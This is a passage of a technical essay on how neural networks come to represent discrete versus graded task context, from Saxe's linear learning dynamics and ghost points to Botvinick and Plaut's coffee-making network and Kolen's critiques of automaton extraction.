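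Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the course of learning for a network whose inputs are uncorrelated and whose modes do not interfere with each other. Let a be the strength of a mode's connections into the hidden layer and b the strength of its connections out of it. The network has learned the mode when the product ab equals s, so the error is ½(s − ab)². Gradient descent with very small steps gives

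τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ sets the time scale. If a and b start out equal, they stay equal. Writing u for ab, the product rule gives

τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Learning is slow at first because u is small, and slow at the end because s − u is small. In between it is fast, so the learning curve is S-shaped. For a starting value u₀, the exact solution is

u(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/u₀).

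The network has learned half of the mode at time (τ/2s) × ln(s/u₀ − 1), and the steep part of the curve lasts about 2τ/s. It therefore learns strong modes first. In a network without a hidden layer, the corresponding equation is τ du/dt = s − u. Learning is then fastest at the start, and a mode that starts from zero is half learned at time 0.69τ, whatever its strength.

A smaller u₀ lengthens the wait but not the rise, so the transition looks more abrupt. In principle, the rise can become arbitrarily short relative to the wait, but the wait grows only with the logarithm of 1/u₀. For s = 1, starting at u₀ = 10⁻⁶ gives a wait of 6.9τ and a rise of 2τ. For the rise to be a tenth as long as the wait, u₀ would have to be below 10⁻¹⁷.

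### Four items in two families

Consider a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow. The two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The strengths of the modes follow from how many properties the items share:

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
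| Canary | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Salmon | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Rose | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The squared singular values are the factors by which this table multiplies certain patterns. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), which treats all items alike, gives 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 in every row. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates animals from plants, gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 in the first row, and the same factor in the others. The patterns that separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose each give 3 − 2 = 1. If every mode starts at one millionth, the learning times are as follows:

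| What the mode captures | s² | s | Half learned at | Length of steep part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What all items share | 7 | 2.65 | 2.8τ | 0.8τ |
| Animals or plants | 3 | 1.73 | 4.1τ | 1.2τ |
| Canary or salmon | 1 | 1 | 6.9τ | 2τ |
| Oak or rose | 1 | 1 | 6.9τ | 2τ |

The network thus learns the hierarchy level by level, even though its training doesn't explicitly specify the levels. At 5.2τ, for example, it has learned 97 per cent of the difference between animals and plants but only 3 per cent of the difference between canary and salmon.

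The stages also produce temporary errors. After the first stage, the network predicts the average over all four items, so its "flies" output for the salmon is 0.25. After the second, it predicts the average over the animals, and the output rises to 0.5. It falls to zero only in the third stage. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) compare such errors to false beliefs that children hold temporarily, such as that worms have bones, and prove that a network without a hidden layer never makes such errors.

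The same researchers found this order from broad to fine in data from a branching process, in which each property passes down a family tree and occasionally changes along the way. Broader divisions always had larger singular values, because more properties vary with them.

The hidden activities for all items start close together near zero. Animals then separate from plants, and finally each item separates from its nearest relative. In the odd-even network, the decisive step went in the opposite direction, from many states to fewer. Both processes depend on small initial weights.

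### Why levels do not give switching

The linear network goes through its stages during training. Once trained, it turns each input into an output in a single pass, and no internal variable holds one value for a while and then changes to another. The robot's network, by contrast, has to hold one subgoal and then switch to another within a single attempt.

Although the linear network learns the hierarchy in sharp stages, its responses after training are also graded. An input halfway between canary and salmon gives 0.5 for "flies" and 0.5 for "swims". Saxe and colleagues use an item's position along the hidden direction that separates birds from fish to measure how typical a bird it is.

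The theory would suggest that the robot's network learns to walk before it learns to track subgoals, because the cycle of leg movements probably accounts for more of the variation in the torques than the colour of the target does. That would be a plausible order for a hierarchy, but a network could learn in this order and still represent the subgoal as a graded quantity.

It is also uncertain how far the theory extends beyond linear networks. Saxe and colleagues found similar learning curves in a network with tanh units but expected the match to depend on the task. Later work describes each plateau as a period when the network is near a *saddle point*, where the error is almost flat but can still fall in some direction. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), this step-by-step progress has been proved for linear networks and some two-layer nonlinear ones, but not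 for the whole training of deeper networks. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) analyses how deep ReLU networks leave the first saddle and cites experiments with several successive plateaus. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes this account as most applicable to early training and simple settings, and insufficient for complex networks.

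A network can improve suddenly even if each of its parts changes gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, describes a controlled experiment on *attention heads*, the units that move information between positions in a transformer. Many heads gradually developed the same kind of behaviour, and their contributions added up to a sharp overall improvement. The shape of a loss curve is therefore poor evidence for discrete structure inside the network.

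### Ghost points

Recurrent networks that have to wait before they respond also tend to improve suddenly during training. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, explain this with a model that has a single activity κ and a single trainable number r:

dκ/dt = r + κ².

If r is negative, there are two resting values, and activity that starts at zero settles at the lower one. As r rises to zero, the two resting values meet and disappear. If r is positive, the activity always increases and eventually shoots upwards. But if r is only slightly positive, the activity moves very slowly near zero, where the resting values used to be. This slow region is called a *ghost*, and unlike an attractor, it delays the activity but doesn't hold it indefinitely. Starting from zero, the activity takes π/(2√r) to escape, which is about 16 time units for r = 0.01 and 157 for r = 0.0001.

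In the simplest task, the output must be 0 until time T and 1 from then until 2T. The model's output switches from 0 to 1 when the activity escapes, so its error is the time between the escape and T. For T = 100, the best value of r is about 0.00025. If training starts with r ten times as large, the model at first switches after 32 time units. The slope of the error with respect to r is π/(4r^1.5), which is about 32 times as steep near the best value as at the start. Gradient descent therefore moves slowly for a long time and then speeds up. In one simulation, the error dropped abruptly after about 1,500 steps. Throughout, r remained positive, so no resting value appeared or disappeared, and the sudden drop came from adjusting a continuous quantity.

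The steep slope also makes training fragile. If one step is so large that r falls below a quarter of its best value, the activity no longer escapes before the task ends. The error then stops depending on r, so its slope is zero and learning stops. The learning rate at which this happens shrinks with the fifth power of T, so a delay twice as long requires a learning rate 32 times smaller. Bengio and colleagues had traced the difficulty of learning long memories to slopes that shrink with time, but in this model it also comes from slopes that are too steep close to the solution.

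In a harder task, a network of 100 units received one of two cues for 10 milliseconds, waited for 50 and then had to indicate which cue it was. The researchers restricted its connections so that two numbers could describe its recurrent activity, which let them draw all its attractors and ghosts. The error fell sharply twice. In the first drop, an attractor formed for each answer, and the network began to distinguish the cues but responded too early. In the second, a ghost formed for each cue and delayed the response. The two drops looked much the same on the error curve, but only the first added stable states. An unrestricted network also formed its attractors first. It later developed a ghost for one cue and delayed its response to the other by taking a longer, curved path through its states.

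A ghost could in principle let a network switch abruptly between subgoals without having a stable state for each, because activity near a ghost changes little for a long time and then changes quickly. The robot would need the timing of the switch to vary, since the walk to the blue square takes longer in some layouts than in others. An input can control this timing. When Dinc and colleagues trained a network to compare two cues separated by a delay, its activity lingered near a ghost until the second cue pushed it onwards. Arriving at a coloured square could have the same effect in the robot's network.

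### From continuous angles to yes-or-no values

The odd-even network received ready-made symbols as input, whereas the robot's network had to find events in a stream of real numbers. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, studied a simple case of this problem. The input to their networks is a pair of angles, each given by its cosine and sine. An angle counts as 1 if it lies in the first half of the circle and as 0 otherwise. The target output is a logical function of these two values, such as "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has to learn both where to divide the circles and how to combine the two values.

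To see how it did this, the researchers measured how far the hidden activity moves when an angle changes slightly. In a trained network with four tanh units, the activity moved a lot near the borders between the two halves of each circle and very little elsewhere. Training had also reduced the connections from the cosines almost to zero, because the sign of the sine alone determines which half an angle is in.

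A single unit that computes tanh(5 sin θ) illustrates the effect. At the border, where θ is 0°, a one-degree change in θ changes the unit's activity by about 0.09. At 30°, the activity is already 0.99, and the same change in θ changes it by only 0.002. The activity is therefore nearly constant over most of each half-circle, but it still varies continuously between the two levels as θ crosses the border.

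The output layer showed a different pattern, which depended on the logical function. With "and", for example, the output is 0 whenever the second angle counts as 0, so moving the first angle across its border then changes the hidden activity but not the output. Brandon and colleagues conclude that these networks first turn the continuous inputs into nearly discrete values and then apply logic to them. In a further comparison on the XOR task, a network with two hidden layers separated these steps, but a network with one hidden layer combined them and performed about as well.

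Small initial weights mattered here too. The training data for networks with 100 hidden units left out a block of angle combinations, and only the networks that started with small weights gave correct answers in that block. These networks had learned the same simple representation of the inputs as the four-unit network, while the others had kept largely random combinations of the inputs.

The sharpness of the borders also depended on the data. Adding random noise to the angles during training made the output change more gradually near the borders and come close to the true probability of each answer. An intermediate value in such a network can therefore correctly represent uncertainty rather than indicate a failure to find the discrete structure.

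These experiments remove the discrete inputs of the odd-even task but keep its discrete targets, which determine where the borders lie. The robot's network had to predict torques, which contain no such labels. They may still contain borders of a kind, because once the robot enters the blue square, the best next movement suddenly depends on where the red square is. A network might become especially sensitive at that point for the same reason that Brandon and colleagues' networks did at the edges of their half-circles. But their networks had no memory. Sensitivity at the border could help the robot's network detect that the robot has just reached blue, but the network would also have to retain that information to keep the robot heading for red.

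## The view that task context stays graded

A network can keep track of its current target without a separate internal state for each target. Botvinick and Plaut argued this in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), a study of how people carry out everyday routines, two decades before the robot experiment. They trained a recurrent network to make coffee and tea in a simulated kitchen. It learned to put whole subtasks, such as adding sugar, in the right order. But it represented the task as one pattern of activity across all its hidden units, and the patterns for related situations overlapped. On this view, the network learns the structure of a task but stores it as positions in a continuous space, where similar contexts lie close together.

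Botvinick and Plaut argued against models built from *schemas*, stored units of knowledge that each represent one routine. The psychologist Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951 that the same action can be followed by different actions, so a person needs some record of the wider context to know what to do next. Many later models supplied this record as a tree of nodes, in which a node for making coffee activates a node for adding sugar, which activates nodes for single actions. Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a well-known coffee-making model of this kind in 2000. According to Botvinick and Plaut, modellers usually built the tree by hand, and the few methods for learning it needed to be given the start and end of each sequence in advance. People seem to find these boundaries partly by knowing the sequences, so the methods assume some of what they should explain.

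### Making coffee and tea

At each step, the network receives the features of the object it is looking at and the object it is holding, and chooses one of 19 actions. Some actions change the scene, such as pouring or stirring, and others only move the gaze. The coffee task is to add grounds, sugar and cream and then drink, which takes 37 steps in the version Botvinick and Plaut print in full. The sugar can come from a packet or a bowl and can be added before or after the cream, so there are four versions. Tea is also made with sugar from either source, but never with cream.

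Sugar is invisible once it is in the cup, and coffee and tea both appear as brown liquid. When the network sees a cup of brown liquid and is holding a spoon, the right action therefore depends on what it has done before:

| What has happened | Correct next action |
|---|---|
| Coffee grounds or sugar are in the cup but not yet stirred | Stir |
| Coffee is stirred, with nothing else added | Look at the sugar or the cream |
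| Coffee with sugar is stirred | Look at the cream |
| Tea with sugar is stirred | Put the spoon down, ready to drink |

The network has 50 hidden units, whose activity ranges from 0 to 1. It learned to produce the next action at each step of the correct sequences, which had no labels for subtasks. In half of the training runs, a cue specified the drink, but only at the first step. The training data also included 267 single situations, one for each possible arrangement of the objects, with every plausible action as the target. The network learned general facts from these, such as that it can put something down only if it is holding something. The task provides more discrete structure than the robot's task, because both its inputs and its actions are discrete.

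In the tests, the network always performed the action with the most active output unit, and the simulation updated the scene accordingly. The network made no errors in 300 runs. In the 100 runs without a cue, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

### The same path, slightly shifted

Botvinick and Plaut examined how the network kept track of context by plotting its hidden states with multidimensional scaling, which places high-dimensional points on a flat map while preserving their distances as far as possible. They compared the steps for adding sugar from a packet when making coffee and when making tea, where the inputs and actions are identical. The hidden states traced two paths of similar shape, slightly shifted from each other. Adding cream before sugar and adding it afterwards also gave two similar paths. Botvinick and Plaut say that the network "shades" its representation of each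 step according to the wider task.

The plots are good evidence of overlap but weaker evidence of gradedness. A finite automaton would also need different states for stirring sugar into coffee and stirring it into tea, because the next action is different. Each plot compares only two contexts, so it doesn't show whether anything could lie between them.

The variety of the test runs is more revealing. In 100 runs with the coffee cue, the network produced the four versions 35, 37, 14 and 14 times. All the runs had the same inputs and actions for the first ten steps and differed only in the random pattern of hidden activity at the start. That pattern contains no information about the task, but ten steps later traces of it must have determined whether the network turned to the sugar or the cream. If the hidden states had merged into one by then, every run would have continued the same way. The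 traces may have been tiny, though. The four versions were equally common in training, so the outputs for sugar and cream were probably almost tied, and the network acts on the larger output however small the difference.

### Slips

Botvinick and Plaut then disturbed the context by adding random noise to every hidden unit after each action. A variance of 0.10 typically shifts a unit by about 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. Around this level, most errors occurred where one subtask ended and another began. The network usually then performed a complete subtask at the wrong time. It added sugar twice, left the sugar out, or put cream in the tea. People make similar slips when distracted. William James described absent-minded people who went to their bedroom to dress for dinner, took off one garment after another, and finally got into bed.

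The researchers explain these slips by the overlap between contexts. The hidden patterns for "stirring sugar into tea" and "stirring sugar into coffee" are close together, so a small shift from the first towards the second can make the network put cream in tea. To test this, they kept the scene at that moment fixed and moved the hidden pattern in small steps from its usual value for tea towards that for coffee. The output for putting the spoon down gradually fell while the output for looking at the cream carton rose. Because the network performs only the action with the larger output, its behaviour switched abruptly where the two curves crossed.

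The crossing point also depended on the mix of drinks in training. Botvinick and Plaut retrained the network with different proportions of tea and coffee and tested it with noise. The odds of adding cream to tea were 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee in training, 0.07 when the two were equally common, and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common. When tea was rarer, a smaller shift towards the coffee pattern was enough to cause the error.

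This experiment shows how sharp behaviour can come from a graded internal state. The output units are smooth functions of the hidden state, though, so some gradual change was unavoidable. The researchers also set the hidden pattern directly and measured only the immediate response, so they did not test whether the network would pull an intermediate pattern back to tea or coffee over the next few steps. They report that the network tends to return to a familiar sequence after an error, and they attribute this to attractors. Their view therefore allows for attractors, but it remains open whether any of them separate one task context from another.

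Another analysis tracked the hidden state over the steps before the network added sugar a second time. On average, the state moved gradually away from the usual pattern for "sugar already added" towards the pattern for "no sugar yet". It was closer to the wrong pattern several steps before the error, but this had no visible effect until the network had to choose the next subtask.

This curve is an average over ten runs, so it could look like a graded memory slowly fading even if the memory in each run flipped from right to wrong in a single step. If each flip came one step later than in the run before, 30 per cent of the runs would have flipped after three steps and 40 per cent after four, and the average would be a straight slope. Only the individual runs could show whether the state drifted or jumped.

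Botvinick and Plaut's most distinctive prediction was that noise would cause more errors in the middle of a subtask than at its end. Their model's patterns for "sugar added" and "no sugar yet" are most alike in the middle of adding cream, when the difference doesn't affect any action, and further apart near the beginning and the end. A single burst of strong noise in the middle of the subtask caused many errors at the next transition, while an equally strong burst at the end caused none. In a later study by Botvinick and Lauren Bylsma, people making coffee also made more errors when interrupted in the middle of a subtask. A model in which every context was equally stable throughout a subtask would not predict this difference.

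With stronger noise, the subtasks themselves fell apart. Botvinick and Plaut counted the actions that did not belong to any completed subtask:

| Variance of the noise | Actions outside completed subtasks |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 3% |
| 0.30 | 11% |
| 0.40 | 42% |
| 0.50 | 58% |

They compare this with action disorganization syndrome, in which brain damage makes people lose track of what they are doing in everyday tasks, and they count the gradual increase as a strength of their account. In Cooper and Shallice's 2000 model, weakening the influence of higher nodes on lower ones produced abrupt changes instead. But a network with fully discrete states would also make more and more errors as noise increased, because the noise would push it out of the right state more often. A smooth rise in errors therefore doesn't show that the states are graded.

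### What overlap is good for

The graded context that leads to these errors also helps the network learn variations of a task. Botvinick and Plaut give the example of a waiter who makes coffee for three regular customers, who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar. A schema model with a single node for adding sugar cannot vary the amount, and one with a separate node for each customer doesn't capture how much the routines have in common. The recurrent network learned all three versions without error, and its hidden states followed similar paths wherever the versions shared steps.

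Such overlap lets learning in one hidden state carry over to another, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the output for "scoop sugar" is a weighted sum of the hidden activities. If the network makes an error in hidden state h₁, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to h₁, which changes the output in another state h₂ in proportion to h₁ · h₂. If each customer has a separate unit, the states might be (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose product is 0, so practice with one customer doesn't change the output for the other. If the states are (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), the product is 0.91, compared with 1.09 for h₁ with itself, so 83 per cent of the improvement carries over. But these two states are only 0.6 apart, compared with 1.41 for the separate ones, so less noise can confuse them.

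The calculation also shows a gap in the argument. Sharing requires patterns to overlap, but they can overlap without varying by degree. The second number in the overlapping states, for example, takes only two values, 0.3 and −0.3, so it could be a discrete label for the customer.

The case for graded context is stronger when the tasks themselves differ by degree. Spreading peanut butter and spreading jelly need nearly the same movements, spreading icing on a cake is somewhat different, and spreading wax on a car is more different still. Botvinick and Plaut use this example to argue that any fixed set of schemas would divide such tasks at an arbitrary point. A network with graded context could reuse more of what it has learned for icing than for wax.

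### Do schemas and goals have to exist?

In a 2006 critique, Cooper and Shallice compared the recurrent network with their own model and concluded that flexible behaviour requires explicit schemas and goals that have causal effects. Their model contains a node for each schema, and goal nodes control whether activity can pass from one level of the tree to the next. Disabling the goal of sweetening the coffee would therefore directly change what the model does. In Botvinick and Plaut's account, a schema is only a convenient description of behaviour, and "the system itself contains no schemas at all".

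The disagreement matters most when something unexpected happens, such as when the lid of the sugar bowl is already off. A system with the goal of an open bowl can compare that goal with the scene and skip removing the lid. A network that has learned sequences doesn't make this comparison. Its next action depends on how closely the scene and its hidden state resemble those in training, so it may well act correctly but isn't guaranteed to.

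Botvinick and Plaut argued in 2004 that such a network can behave as if it had goals, for example by sipping until the cup is empty. But in both of the sequences they print in full, the cup is empty after exactly two sips, so a network that counted to two would do equally well. Testing the network with a cup that takes three sips to empty would distinguish between the two explanations.

Cooper and Shallice also ran additional simulations and took the results as evidence of theoretical and empirical difficulties for the recurrent account. One concern was how far the training data determine the network's normal behaviour and its errors. The original experiment gives this concern some support. With a noise variance of 0.20, 77 per cent of the network's errors were omissions, and their share grew with the total number of errors, as it does in patients. Cooper and Shallice's earlier model had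 failed to reproduce this growth. Botvinick and Plaut attribute this growth partly to the network's growing preference for actions that fit many situations, such as putting something down or looking at another object. The network acquired this preference largely from the 267 single situations added to its training.

The match with patients still has some value, because people do put things down in more situations than they peel cartons open, and the added examples were meant to represent that experience. But the result then depends on an assumption about experience as well as on how the network represents context.

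Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, gave three answers to the critique:

- Cooper and Shallice had mistaken superficial details of one implementation for fundamental features of the theory.
- They had underestimated what recurrent networks as a class can compute.
- They had partly mischaracterised how the two accounts relate to each other.

The answer about implementation is reasonable in principle, since a theory of human action shouldn't depend on a network having 50 hidden units. Botvinick and Plaut supported it with several adjustments to address particular criticisms. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, rejected the distinction between theory and implementation and objected that the adjustments might interact. The objection about interactions is strong. Even if new training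 examples correct one kind of error and a change to the network corrects another, researchers would still need to test a network with both changes to show that it makes the right errors overall.

The appeal to computational power is correct, but it supports the graded view less than it seems to, because a recurrent network can also implement a finite automaton and could learn units that act as explicit goals. If a more capable recurrent network solved the problems that Cooper and Shallice raised, a researcher would still have to look inside it to find out whether it used graded context or had learned something like schemas.

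The two accounts have more in common than the dispute suggests. In both, an internal signal biases the choice among the actions prompted by the scene. Botvinick and Plaut accepted in 2004 that people sometimes use explicit goals, and that planning and problem-solving would probably require additions to their network. Their claim was about routine behaviour, whereas Cooper and Shallice wanted an account of flexible behaviour in general and asked how the systems for routine and non-routine action work together.

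Botvinick and Plaut showed that a network can carry out a hierarchical routine without a hierarchy of schemas in its design, which refutes the claim that such behaviour always requires one. Cooper and Shallice have the better case on flexibility, because even perfect reproduction of trained sequences doesn't show that a network can cope with a changed situation. The clustering of slips between subtasks doesn't favour either side, because *The Goal Circuit Model*, which presents a later model from the critics' side by Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, also describes these transitions as less coherent and more prone to error.

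### Levels in different layers

The coffee network mixes all levels of context in a single pool of units, which seems hard to reconcile with evidence that different areas of the brain deal with different levels of a task. In later simulations, Botvinick therefore arranged the recurrent units in layers. Through training, different layers came to represent different levels of context. So a hierarchy can appear in a network's layout even if the context within each layer remains graded. (Networks with fast and slow units can separate levels too.)

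The same caution applies to the network that predicts the robot's actions. If one layer carries information about the current colour and another mostly about leg movements, the network has separated two levels of the task. The colour layer could still represent "blue" and "red" as two regions of a continuous space, with usable states between them.

### How to measure gradedness

The nearly binary gate in the robot experiment doesn't show whether task context is graded, because it concerns only when the context changes. If context is graded, three more specific predictions should hold, all of which would fail for a network with a few discrete subgoal states.

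One is that *intermediate states* should occur while the network is running normally. For the coffee network, let m(tea) and m(coffee) be the average hidden states at the same step of the two tasks. The position of any hidden state h between them is

p = (h − m(tea)) · (m(coffee) − m(tea)) / |m(coffee) − m(tea)|²,

which is 0 at the tea average and 1 at the coffee average. If the context is discrete, the values of p from many single runs should form two groups, near 0 and 1. If it is graded, they should also fill the space between, at least under mild noise. The averages should come from separate runs, so that the same data don't define the scale and test it.

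Values near 0.5 can also reflect uncertainty, as in the networks that Brandon and colleagues trained on noisy angles. The measurement should therefore use moments when the current subgoal is unambiguous from the recording.

Testing for *blends* requires an intervention. A researcher would set the hidden state halfway between two contexts, as Botvinick and Plaut did, but then let the network run for several more steps and follow p. If p moves to 0 or 1, the network has an attractor for each context. If it stays near 0.5, the network either has a graded context or copies whatever state it receives, and the researcher has to use its behaviour to tell which. The coffee network's behaviour doesn't help much because the network must choose one action at a time. The robot's torques are continuous, so it can show a blend by walking between the two squares. As with the slips, the researcher has to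 look at single attempts, because a robot that heads for the blue square half the time and the red square the other half also has an average direction between them.

The third expectation is that a subtask should carry *traces of the wider context*, even when that context no longer matters. The robot's sixteen recorded tasks allow a clean test, because they include the sequences 0, 2, 1 and 3, 2, 1, where the colours are numbered 0 to 3. While the robot is walking to colour 1, the last target in both sequences, it no longer matters which colour came first. It has also just come from colour 2 in both cases, so its position reveals little about the first colour. Once the robot has turned towards colour 1, a linear probe could be used to predict the first colour from the network's activations. If the hidden states for the two sequences had merged, the probe would do no better than guessing.

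A successful probe would not be conclusive, because a discrete network can keep redundant states, as van Rossem and Saxe's odd-even network did. The distances between contexts would be more informative. A researcher could extend the waiter's task to customers who take zero, one, two or three spoonfuls of sugar and compare the hidden states at a step that all four versions share, such as picking up the cream. In a graded space, the state for one spoonful should be closer to the state for two than to the state for three. We would not expect that order if the network had learned four unrelated labels. To test whether the network uses the order, the researcher could move the state for one spoonful towards the state for three before the network reaches the sugar, and check whether it adds two spoonfuls.

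## The view that the observer supplies the discrete states

A recording of a network's hidden states is a list of real numbers, and hardly any two entries are exactly equal. To count the network's discrete states, an observer has to decide which differences to ignore. Sceptics argue that this decision is often the only source of the discreteness. The argument began in the early 1990s as a criticism of a popular way of analysing recurrent networks, in which researchers grouped a trained network's hidden states and constructed a finite automaton from the groups.

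### Reading an automaton off a network

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small artificial grammar. The grammar consists of nodes joined by lettered arrows, and each string records the letters along one path from start to finish. Every letter occurs at two places with different continuations, so the current letter alone doesn't determine what can come next. Tested on 70,000 random strings, the trained network accepted all the grammatical ones and rejected all the others. The researchers then recorded the hidden activity after each letter and used cluster analysis to group the patterns by similarity, and the groups matched the nodes of the grammar.

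Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, extracted complete automata from networks that accept or reject strings of zeros and ones. Each hidden unit in these networks has an activity between 0 and 1. The procedure has four steps:

1. Divide each unit's range into q equal parts. With N units, this cuts the space of hidden states into q^N cells, so six units and q = 2 give 64 cells.
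2. Start from the network's initial hidden state, feed in each possible symbol, and note which cell the network reaches.
3. Treat each new cell as a new state of the automaton and continue from there. If a symbol leads to a cell that is already on the list, draw an arrow to that state.
4. When no new cells appear, combine redundant states.

In one test, researchers trained networks on strings from a randomly generated ten-state automaton that they had not seen. They extracted the same ten-state machine from a network with ten units at q = 2 and from a network with six units at q = 2, 3 and 4, and it matched the original automaton. Other values of q gave machines that were all different and usually had more than 100 states. The researchers therefore recommend choosing the small machine that turns up most often. This is a sensible way to find an unknown grammar, but it is weaker evidence about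 the network, because the observer picks the simplest of several descriptions.

The extracted machine also made no errors, while the networks misclassified up to about 1 per cent of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 digits. It therefore can't be an exact description of any network that made errors.

Cleeremans and colleagues had their own reservations. Within each cluster, the hidden states formed smaller groups according to the path that led to the node, and a finite automaton would not record that path. The hidden states also matched the nodes cleanly only when the network had barely enough units. When strings were limited to eight letters, a network with 15 units used information about the path in its predictions. It predicted two possible letters after TSSXXV but only one after the longer TSSSXXV, although both strings lead to the same node. The same three researchers later titled a paper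 *Graded State Machines*.

### Small differences that grow

Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argues that extracted automata can be illusions. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Extraction methods group hidden states into cells or clusters by how close they are now, but nearby states may lead to different outputs later.

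Kolen demonstrated this with a network of three tanh units that receives no input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of one unit. At first, a thousand starting states within a ball of radius 0.01 all gave the same output. At the seventh step, some gave A and others B, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the network's whole range of activity.

The problem is easier to follow in a simpler system that Kolen also mentions. It doubles a number at each step, drops the whole-number part, and outputs A, B or C depending on which third of the range from 0 to 1 the result is in. Starting from 0.2, the number goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2. Starting from 0.201, the system gives the same outputs for the first six steps. At the seventh step, the two numbers are 0.6 and 0.728, so the first gives B and the second gives C. Because the difference doubles at every step, making the cells a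 thousand times smaller delays the failure by only about ten steps.

### A point on a circle

Kolen also objected to the choice of cells, and this objection holds even if small differences never grow. The example is a set of points that move around a circle at different fixed speeds. If an observer notes at regular intervals whether a point is on the left or the right, the records follow a pattern that no finite automaton can capture, because each run of "left" has to be about as long as the run of "right" before it. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the records require an even more powerful kind of machine, although the motion is the same. *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, an earlier paper by Kolen and Jordan Pollack, makes the general claim that observing a system more or less finely can change both the apparent number of states and the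 type of machine.

The choice of cells can also make a system look simpler than it is. Suppose a point moves round a circle of length 1 in steps of 0.251, and an observer divides the circle into four equal cells, A to D. The point starts at the edge of A:

| Step | Position | Cell | Prediction of a four-state cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A | A |
| 1 | 0.251 | B | B |
| 2 | 0.502 | C | C |
| 3 | 0.753 | D | D |
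| 4 | 0.004 | A | A |
| … | … | … | … |
| 249 | 0.499 | B | B |
| 250 | 0.750 | D | C |
| 251 | 0.001 | A | D |

Each step is 0.001 longer than a cell, so the point lands 0.001 further into its cell every time. An observer who watches for 200 steps sees a perfect four-state cycle, but at step 250 the point skips C.

The mistake can go unnoticed even in a longer recording. Some extraction methods choose each arrow of the automaton by majority vote, and 249 out of every 250 moves go to the next cell, so they discard the slip. The resulting automaton predicts 99.6 per cent of single moves correctly. But when it runs on its own, it falls one cell further behind at each slip and is right for only 250 of the first 1,000 steps, no better than guessing. The point visits 1,000 positions before it returns to its start. If the step were an irrational number close to 0.251, the point would never return,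 and the system would have infinitely many states.

### Clusters without training

A third criticism is that the clusters can form without training. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a network with two hidden units random connection strengths and fed it every string of up to eight letters from the grammar that Cleeremans and colleagues had used. The untrained network's hidden states formed tight groups according to the last two letters. In this grammar, those letters determine the current node. For example, T followed by S leads to node 1, and X followed by S leads to node 5. An output layer would only have to map each group to the right node.

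The groups appear because each input squeezes the whole space of hidden states into a small region. Consider a single unit that reads zeros and ones and updates its activity by

h(next) = ¼h + ¾x,

where x is the current digit. If h starts anywhere between 0 and 1, the last two digits confine it to one of four short ranges:

| Last two digits | Range of h |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 to 0.06 |
| 1, 0 | 0.19 to 0.25 |
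| 0, 1 | 0.75 to 0.81 |
| 1, 1 | 0.94 to 1 |

A cluster analysis of a unit that has learned nothing would find two clear groups, each with two subgroups. Kolen concludes that the most cited "discovery" of recurrent networks is "a property independent of its training".

This conclusion goes too far. In an untrained network, the last letter has the largest effect on the state, so the states after T, S and X, S are close together even though the two sequences lead to different nodes. In the trained network of Cleeremans and colleagues, the state after X, S was in the same cluster as the state after V, V, which leads to the same node. Training had regrouped the states by which letters could come next.

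Squeezing also can't explain discrete states in tasks that need a longer memory. The strings 011 and 111 have the same last two digits, but the first contains an even number of ones and the second an odd number. An untrained network puts them in the same group, so the states that van Rossem and Saxe found in their odd-even network can't have come from squeezing alone.

For such tasks, training has to counteract the squeezing. When Cleeremans and colleagues made the last letter of each string depend on the first, a network with 15 hidden units still could not predict which of two endings was correct after training on 2.4 million letters. In another version, the first letter also slightly changed the probabilities of the letters in between. Information about the first letter then helped to predict those letters too, and the network predicted 67 per cent of the last letters correctly.

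### Networks that correct small differences

Kolen's chaotic network shows that a recurrent network can magnify small differences, but not that it has to. Omlin and Giles (1994), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, built networks that shrink them. They gave each state of an automaton its own unit and set the relevant connections to H or −H. In simplified form, the activity x of a unit that maintains itself follows

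x(next) = 1 / (1 + e^(H(1 − 2x)/2)).

Rescaling the activity to run from −1 to 1 turns this into the tanh unit described earlier, with a feedback weight of H/4. It therefore has two attractors, and can store one bit, only if H is above 4.

In a large network, the weak activity of all the "off" units adds up, so larger automata need a larger H. Omlin and Giles prove that the network gives the same answers as the automaton for strings of any length if H is large enough. For a random automaton with 100 states, their proof guarantees this at H = 10.4. In practice, the network made no errors on 1,000 strings of 1,000 digits each once H was above 6.3.

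In principle, this answers the objection about growing differences, because continuous units can represent a finite automaton without any loss over time. Omlin and Giles state that they don't claim training would find such a solution.

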